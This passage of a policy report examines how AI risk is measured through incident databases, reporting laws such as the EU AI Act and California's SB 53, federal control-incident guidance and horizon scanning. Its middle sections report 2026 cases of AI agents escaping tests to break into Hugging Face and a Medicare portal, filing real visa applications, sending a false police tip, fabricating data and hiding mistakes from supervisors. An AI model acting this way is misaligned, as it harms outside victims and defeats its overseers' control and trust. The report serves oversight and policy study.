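| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
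| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, with little harm, because controls work |

A type of incident can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working.

They first tried to assign the phases automatically, based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising. Self-driving cars were a good test case because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days, so the state has a fairly complete record to compare with the news.

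The AI Incident Database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, based on 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports must account for much of the mean. No incidents occurred in 57% of the months.

The two records had almost nothing in common. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, and allowing for a two-month lag raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. The rules assigned both records to the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.06. A perfect match would score 1. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025,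 cover only 74.)

Some of the mismatch comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Its collisions in the state record then fell to nearly zero, but news coverage surged, so the suspension looks like an increase in risk in the news-based record.

The test is a somewhat unfair measure of the database, which was not meant to list Californian collisions. The database's self-driving incidents include events in other states and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. But anyone tracking the safety of these cars from news stories would face the same problem.

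Accounting for miles driven changes the interpretation of incident counts less than Abraham and colleagues suggest. They compared 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 with 23.4 million autonomous miles, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was flat while the rate fell, and they conclude that the incidents are due to more driving rather than greater danger. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant, and the mileage data cover only California, while the incident data also include other places.

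### Why experts should assign the phase

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics should do no more than inform a panel of people who know the technology. Besides the poor match with the Californian record, they found that the automatically assigned phases could depend on an arbitrary choice. A slight change to the threshold for a "high" level of incidents moved 26 months, a fifth of the whole period, between "endemic and mitigated" and "endemic and unmitigated", which mean very different things to a regulator.

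To show what people could add, they read the reports without using the state's data. They left out Tesla's cars, which a human driver supervises, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mostly on the number of miles driven. They then identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in the database in June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. Two of these coincided with important breaks in the statistics.

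This is weak evidence that experts do better. There was no independent panel, and the human judgements, unlike the automatic ones, were not scored against the Californian record. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how safe each car was. The evidence that the automatic method failed is much stronger.

Deepfakes were a test of the method in a case with no official record. The database had 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, from 1,114 reports, and the median delay since 2021 was one day. The raw numbers rose sharply in 2023. The corrected numbers rose a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Varying the assumptions, such as how fast a GitHub star loses its weight, didn't change this result.

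The six-phase rules labelled those 43 months "endemic and mitigated" because the level was moderate and slightly falling. Abraham and colleagues overrode this label and chose "unmitigated", since nobody had shown that any outside measure had brought deepfakes under control, a fact the statistics couldn't provide. Their label rests on a judgement other experts might dispute, so a panel would need to publish its reasons.

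Such labels can spread quickly to the press. In early 2026 an AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a "study" had found it happening on an industrial scale.

### Comparing two years instead of naming a phase

Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, use a less demanding framework that compares two periods to try to establish only the direction of change. It starts with a question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a given time? To fill in this form, analysts must state what they count as exposure.

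They then estimate harm and exposure for each period from the best evidence available. An official record comes first, followed by a combination of partial sources, followed by expert opinion. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. The results lead to one of five answers:

- Escalating: harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
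- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is steady or rising.
- Receding: harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.
- Unclassifiable: the evidence can't settle one or both trends.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its users have such a conversation in a given week. Applying this rate to all the main chatbots, they estimated 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend counts as "mitigating".

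A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. The figures in the millions are probably too high, because OpenAI measured how often its models gave bad answers in conversations it described as challenging, and the models may do better in ordinary ones. This would matter less for the trend if the overestimate were the same in both years.

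Mengesha and colleagues rely on the general point that a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. The bias would not have cancelled in the invented chatbot example, because the chance of being reported doubled. Comparing two periods also misses anything that rises and falls within one of them, which a monthly series could reveal.

The two approaches differ most over deliberate harm. Abraham and colleagues classified deepfakes as endemic, using GitHub stars to measure exposure. Mengesha and colleagues examined a narrower category, deepfake scams, and found them unclassifiable because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Their more cautious answer seems right for anyone who needs a rate, but a government that only wants to know whether deepfakes have become a lasting problem could reasonably accept the endemic classification.

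### What counts as one incident?

All these methods need a definition of an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues list several open questions about it, including whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database includes them only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The OECD would classify an event without actual harm as a hazard, the same category it uses for forecasts, and some legal definitions exclude near misses. A safeguard that starts working could therefore reduce the number of events in one collection without changing the number in another.

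Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding new categories fixes this but makes it harder to compare incidents across decades.

The hardest question may be where one incident ends and another begins. If the same failure recurs, or one model harms many people in separate places, an editor could record a single incident or thousands. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and the AI Incident Database has an entry for each. In July, the chat service Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the database has a single entry for all the bans. If each ban counted as an incident, the bans would outnumber all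 the other incidents in the database by more than four to one.

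## Incident reports from developers to governments

Public databases rely mostly on the press, so they miss failures that only the developer knows about. A government can learn of these if developers have to report them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The slides distinguish this from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

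Whether a developer must report an incident depends on which events the law covers. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems although no one had told them to, and it is doubtful that any law in force required their developers to report the break-ins to a government.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or prioritises emergency patients. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must report any "serious incident" to national authorities but need not report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a serious incident is an event that directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights,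 or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Suppose a hospital's triage software, built on such a model, gives a patient the wrong priority and the patient dies. The software company would have ten days to tell the national authority. The model's developer might also have to report the death to the AI Office, but the developer may never hear about it, because the hospital deals with the software company.

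California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
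- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception is exempt.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first heading until someone was injured. The second heading is also narrow, because the statute limits "catastrophic risk" to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

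The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, and Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same one. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set its own threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities | No | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed; delay proposed |
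| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No, on the Act's definition | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
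| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | As in California | Beginning of 2027 |

The start date for high-risk systems is the least settled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, in most cases to December 2027. A duty to report on high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that define and govern them apply.

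The deadlines are less strict than they look because they generally start when the company becomes aware of the event. A developer that takes three months to notice what its agent did still meets every deadline in the table if it reports the event the next day.

### The federal demand and its legal force

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House asked for such reports anyway, in the first action of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. The action was prompted by Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes an instruction to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, and calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more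 power over AI companies. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force did not say what the penalty would be. As a group of advisers, it can't create a legal duty, so the government would need an existing law to punish a company that stayed silent, and one may be hard to find. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself there may be nobody who intended it. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced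 a bill to close this gap by making both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

Within days, the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a way for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. By 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers' reports, though this falls well short of requiring developers to use them.

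### The move to limit liability

At the same November meeting, the task force shifted from threats to incentives for reporting, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect from legal consequences. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), based on a statement from the administration, describes options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats standards for AI developers as a separate subject. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites an unnamed official who said that the liability limits were meant to encourage AI companies to report, and presents this as a reversal of October's warning.

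Other evidence mostly supports the narrower account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes protection for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to affected companies that voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

A White House memo of 7 December told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026).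 Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they reported.

The memo therefore doesn't itself give any company immunity. It is also poorly suited to reports of an AI developer's own failures. If an agent breaks into a bank, the bank has suffered a cybersecurity incident and could use the new protection. The agent's developer might argue that its own report covers the same incident. But an agent that fills in a real government form, without breaking into anything, hasn't obviously caused a cybersecurity incident.

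Congress could offer firmer protection than agencies can. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that exchange information about digital threats, but its future is uncertain. Reuters reported in November that the act would expire in December, and Geller also describes its expiry as a future risk, but Stan writes that its protections lapsed in January.

### Control incidents and near misses

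NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives a definition of a control incident that fits the events of 2026 better than any in the statutes. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes a significant uninstructed action that breaches limits set by its operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and may be policies, technical controls or security measures meant to keep the agent to its task or to keep people in charge of it. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

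An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of a payroll system. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter the real payroll system, and changes nothing. This would be a control incident if the developer had limited the task to the copy. If the agent instead entered the real system because a criminal had hidden an instruction in the file, the guidance would treat the action as instructed, and the main problem would be the attack on the agent.

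A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. In the payroll example, an engineer might stop the run when the agent has found the password and is preparing to use it.

This draws the line between incident and near miss differently from the EU. An agent that enters a stranger's network and does no damage has caused a control incident, but under the AI Act the same event could at most be a near miss. A federal count would therefore show more incidents than a European one even if the agents in both had behaved identically.

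The guidance also separates control incidents, in which an AI system causes the harm, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The harm in a control incident need not involve hacking. The guidance's examples include moving machinery without permission, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders.

The guidance lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should give agents only the access they need, decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, and test their monitors. After an incident, according to Hoefer's summary, they should reconstruct what the agent did from tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. The reporting stage covers reports to affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance is meant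 for organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them, which matters because outside laboratories run some of the riskiest tests.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. The agency's further plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do when something goes wrong.

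### Four cases from 2026

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing the government at a general public inbox. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) dates the breach to June and the notice to September, so OpenAI must have discovered it around August.

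Both Anthropic cases involved models under test, and neither involved a break-in. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The other model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

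| Case | Event | Developer found out | Authorities told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Early summer | Several weeks later, from Hugging Face | EU AI Office, after OpenAI found out | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | About August | September | By 23 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By early October | By early October | Early October |
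| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

The delays have different causes. Anthropic took roughly two months or more to notice the police tip and then perhaps a week or two to tell the police, who complained about the delay. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference, because it would have started in late September. With a 72-hour deadline, the Australian government could have learned of the Medicare breach nearly four weeks earlier. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A law can provide for a short first notice followed by a full report, as Article 73 does.

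A longer delay also leaves the victim exposed. If an agent has found a way into a portal, criminals may find it too, and the owner can't close it without knowing about it. In the police case, officers could have spent two months investigating a crime that never happened.

### Did any rule require a report?

The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the year's breakouts has clearly met California's definition. New York and Illinois will have shorter deadlines but cover essentially the same events, so their laws would probably not have required reports on these cases either.

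It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the breach arguably caused none of the four results that make an incident serious. Commission guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though the guidance isn't binding. If the office eventually penalises OpenAI for an inadequate report, OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report at all, and companies might conclude that reporting voluntarily leads to an investigation they could have avoided by staying silent.

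No rule in the table clearly required a report in the other three cases. The Medicare breach came closest to requiring one, since a health scheme may count as critical infrastructure, but entering a statistics portal is much less serious than seriously and irreversibly disrupting the scheme. The visa applications and the police tip caused inconvenience at most. California's deception clause doesn't obviously cover them, because filing a real form instead of a practice one is different from deceiving the developer, and neither event seems to have raised the risk of a catastrophe.

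The federal demand came after all four events, but the federal definition fits the Anthropic cases well. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and a false tip to the police is an unauthorised communication with an outside party, one of the guidance's examples. If the practices had been compulsory in the spring, Anthropic would probably have had to report both, though again only after noticing them.

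It is unclear who should report an incident that happens during outside testing. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The laboratory had the logs, but the state laws require the developer to report. A law that covered only developers would have to make sure that testers told them promptly.

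### What developers publish by their own choice

OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for reporting misalignment, where an AI system's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values. Wheatley describes the framework as a way for users to report such behaviour. OpenAI released six of its own cases alongside the framework, all from the previous six months and involving systems still in development. In these cases, agents invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes from the people supervising them.

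The statutes mostly don't cover these events. An agent that hides its mistakes from its developer comes closer to meeting California's deception clause than any of the four break-ins and false submissions, but the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Compulsory reporting would therefore probably not have given governments the useful evidence in OpenAI's cases.

OpenAI said that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading laboratories can examine. Its framework partly meets that standard, because a published case lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. But outsiders can't tell from six published cases how many OpenAI found, and no official can compel it to release the rest or check its account against the logs. Anthropic's detailed report on its own breakouts has the same limitation, and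 a rival that published nothing might look safer than either company.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies whose systems agents had breached, and AI firms' own announcements. Compulsory reporting hardly contributed. Its brief recommends that US states and the EU:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
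2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to tell which agent took an action and who was running it;
5. specify what data frontier developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports;
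7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two would change the most. OpenAI's six cases and the Anthropic cases all came from systems in development, and almost none caused the kind of harm that current definitions require. Near-miss reports might also have given some warning of the Hugging Face breach. According to an earlier news report that Reuters links to, OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. A report could have helped only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the probing at the time.

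Attribution and data preservation address part of that problem. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a company that found an agent in its network could contact the developer the same day, and the developer could search its logs for other victims. Outsiders are often the first to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But none of GovAI's seven recommendations sets a standard for how quickly a developer should detect what its own agents are doing. The police tip suggests that such a standard could save more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

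The case for independent investigations also comes from Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of this year's incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An investigator with legal powers could decide which logs to read. The EU does not currently require such an investigator, even when a developer has reported an incident.

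### Carnegie's assessment of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, is more favourable to the Californian law, SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, because the companies have most of the expertise. It also gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

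It also lists what California still has to do. The state needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI systems, must decide how to sort the incident information it receives, and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The last task is especially important because checking companies' claims requires evidence to compare them with, and incident reports are one of the few sources that could contradict a claim that a safeguard works. The government will receive few such reports under a definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach.

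Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer now works at the Californian office that receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These roles give them practical knowledge, but it helps to read their report alongside GovAI's sharper criticism of the same law.

Carnegie and GovAI can both be right, because California could keep SB 53's general approach but bring its definition of an incident closer to the federal agencies'. The state would then receive reports on events like those of 2026 without having to prescribe how companies build or test their models.

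### Burden and overreporting

Developers can fairly complain about duplication. From 2027, a single fatal incident could require reports to three American states and the EU, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to two weeks, plus anything the federal government asks for. The White House task force has also called for clearer and less duplicative requirements. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for a shared form, which would remove much of this work. The states' nearly identical definitions would make a shared form easier to use.

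Near misses are harder to handle because there may be so many of them. Suppose ten developers each report 40 a week, and a government analyst needs half a day to assess each one. Assessing each week's 400 reports would take 200 working days, or 40 full-time analysts. A smaller office would fall behind, and a warning of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face could wait behind hundreds of reports of agents trying to open the wrong folder.

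Severity tiers would help. If 2% of the 400 reports were serious enough to need individual attention, the office would assess eight, which would take four days. Companies could submit the other 392 as entries in a monthly data file that software can search for patterns. Since companies would choose the tier themselves, the office should also check a random 5% of the lower tier, about 20 reports, for underrated incidents. These checks would add ten days, so three analysts could do the work.

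The tiers need to depend on facts that are easy to establish. MIT's two expert reviewers often disagreed when they rated the severity of AI incidents, and company lawyers would have more reason to disagree. The tiers could instead depend on whether the agent left its test environment, whether it reached someone else's system, and whether it concealed what it had done. The federal practices call for each developer to set its own severity scores and leave common scores to future work. Until common scores exist, one company may rate an event as minor that another would rate as serious.

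### Legal exposure and safe harbours

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered the failure and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late and write as little as possible.

The administration makes this conflict worse by wanting lawsuits to discipline AI companies while also wanting those companies to volunteer the evidence that the lawsuits would need. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make reporting riskier still, since an honest report could then help to convict someone. A company that has to pay for the harm its agents do will take more care, but the more a government relies on liability, the less it should expect from voluntary reports.

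A safe harbour is a promise that information a company volunteers in good faith will not create legal or regulatory risk for it. American aviation has used a version since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous events to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The system has succeeded partly because NASA, which collects the reports, has no power to punish anyone. The AI task force offers less reassurance because its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring cases against AI companies.

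If reporting an incident gave a developer immunity, a reckless developer might report quickly and leave its victims without compensation. A narrower safe harbour avoids most of this problem by protecting only the report. Regulators could not use the report as evidence, but victims could still sue and prove their case with logs and witness testimony. The developer could lose the protection if it had concealed the incident or failed to fix the cause.

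The conditions could also reward early detection. Under the present rules, a developer that monitors its agents closely discovers more events than one that barely monitors them, and so has more to report and to defend in court. If protection covered only events reported within, say, 30 days of when they happened, developers would have a reason to monitor closely. Under that rule, Anthropic would have lost protection for the police tip and for the visa applications filed in May. A federal agency's promise of protection would still leave developers open to private lawsuits and state prosecution, so a safe harbour broad enough to change their lawyers' advice would probably need an act of Congress.

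## Looking for developments that no measure yet covers

Benchmarks, compute thresholds, business surveys and incident reports cover only what someone has already thought to track. The EU's AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 training operations, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gained much of its ability by reasoning at length before it answered. A regulator who watched only training compute would have missed part of the reason for the improvement.

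Horizon scanning is an attempt to notice such developments early. As Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, a reviewer of evidence ordinarily starts by defining the topic, while a horizon scanner has to search beyond what is already known, in as many sources as possible. Most of what a scan turns up is therefore irrelevant, and much of the work is discarding it.

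### From a prompting trick to a product

The idea behind o1 began as a way of writing prompts. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* uses it as an example of a common route for progress, in which people first get better results by adding something around a model and a developer later builds the improvement into the model. People outside the top laboratories can start such advances. A government team scanning for new developments at the time could have followed this one through six steps.

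The team would first need a specific question, because "What is new in AI?" covers every development. For example, officials about to base a law on training compute might have asked whether anything could make models much more capable without more training.

The monitoring team would then gather signals. O'Keefe's *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* lists the sources that a British health-research unit uses: clinical trials, funding, patents, scientific literature, citation patterns and experts. AI requires a different mix. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which is slow for this field, while researchers post preprints as soon as they finish them. Job advertisements can reveal what a secretive company is working on. Specialist forums are often the earliest source and the least reliable. For example, players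 of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed in 2020 that the model did arithmetic better when a character explained each step. In January 2022 Google researchers posted a preprint on the same effect, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Showing one large model a few worked solutions raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%.

A filter has to pick this preprint out from thousands of others. It could have done so because the gain was large, the result bore directly on the question, and in May 2022 a second group got similar gains just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The forum posts alone would probably have failed the filter, and it would have been reasonable to exclude them.

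Impact and uncertainty need separate judgements. The impact could be large, because a model that improves by writing more before it answers can become more capable after training has ended. But in 2022 nobody knew whether the effect would extend far beyond school arithmetic, or whether developers could train models to do it well. A signal with high impact and high uncertainty doesn't justify a new rule yet, but it is a good reason to write down what would settle the matter, such as a laboratory starting to reward models for good reasoning steps, as OpenAI did in research it published in May 2023.

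The team would then pass the item to a named owner, in this case the official drafting the compute threshold. There was time to act on it, since EU negotiators didn't reach a political agreement on the Act until December 2023, nearly two years after the Google preprint. The drafters did partly guard against weaknesses in the threshold by letting the Commission amend it and designate models on other grounds.

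Finally, the team would review its misses. If nobody read the preprint, the team needs better sources. If the filter rejected it, the criteria are wrong, and if the owner ignored it, more scanning won't help. The review should also include signals that the team forwarded but that came to nothing, because tracing o1 backwards makes the right preprint look obvious even though many other prompting tricks from 2022 led nowhere.

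### Fifteen alternatives to scaling

In April 2026 CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published a scan of this kind. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the scan identified 15 approaches, besides building ever larger models, that could shape the next generation of AI. They include new model designs, other training methods and new kinds of hardware. CETaS assessed how far each could fix current weaknesses in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for AISI, identified the same four limitations as of September 2025.

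CETaS expected progress to come more from combinations of approaches, especially in post-training, tool use and system design, than from a single breakthrough. It also warned that newer approaches can look worse than they are, because developers have spent years optimising the existing ones. An analyst who compares a new method with the best current model may therefore reject it too early. A fairer comparison would be with current methods at the same stage of development, or at the same small scale.

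The study still predicted that computing power would keep separating leading countries from the rest. In *The UK at the AI frontier* (2026), published the same month, Digital Catapult was more doubtful about scale. It reported signs that scaling alone was bringing diminishing returns, and hoped that a shift to smaller, specialised models would help Britain compete. The faster fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI disclosed in November is some evidence against this, though better methods rather than size may explain it. Either way, a team looking for alternatives to the main approach still has to monitor that approach too.

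CETaS's main institutional proposal was a standing AI assessment function for UK national security, staffed from several disciplines. One reason to make it permanent is that a list of 15 approaches goes out of date quickly. CETaS thought automated AI research could greatly increase the number of approaches that researchers pursue at once, in which case an annual study would always be behind. CETaS already does something more modest: its staff meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technological trends that could affect security and defence (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026, *CETaS Outlook*). A standing function could add staff dedicated to following signals between meetings.

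### Asking a panel of experts

Judging a signal's impact usually means asking experts, but in a meeting people defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. A Delphi study avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. The organisers put the same questions to a panel several times. After each round, they show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons people gave, and the panellists can revise their own answers. Some early disagreement disappears because people had understood a question differently, so any that remains at the end is more likely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

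For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

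In the first scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the panel lowered both estimates to about 12%. Even then, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

In the survey, "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The published figures are averages, and experts disagreed most about the extremes. If nine experts say 5% and one says 80%, the average is 12.5%, above the 10% line although nine of the ten are well below it. Adding or multiplying the figures doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one could set off another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists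 are specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

The fixed list matters more than any of this for horizon scanning. The 24 categories came from a review of 74 earlier frameworks, so the panel could rank known risks but had little chance to add new ones. The survey included a question about harm to AI systems themselves, but its severity scale did not cover such harm, experts interpreted the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. A Delphi study meant to find new risks would start with an open round, in which panellists propose items before anyone rates them.

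### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

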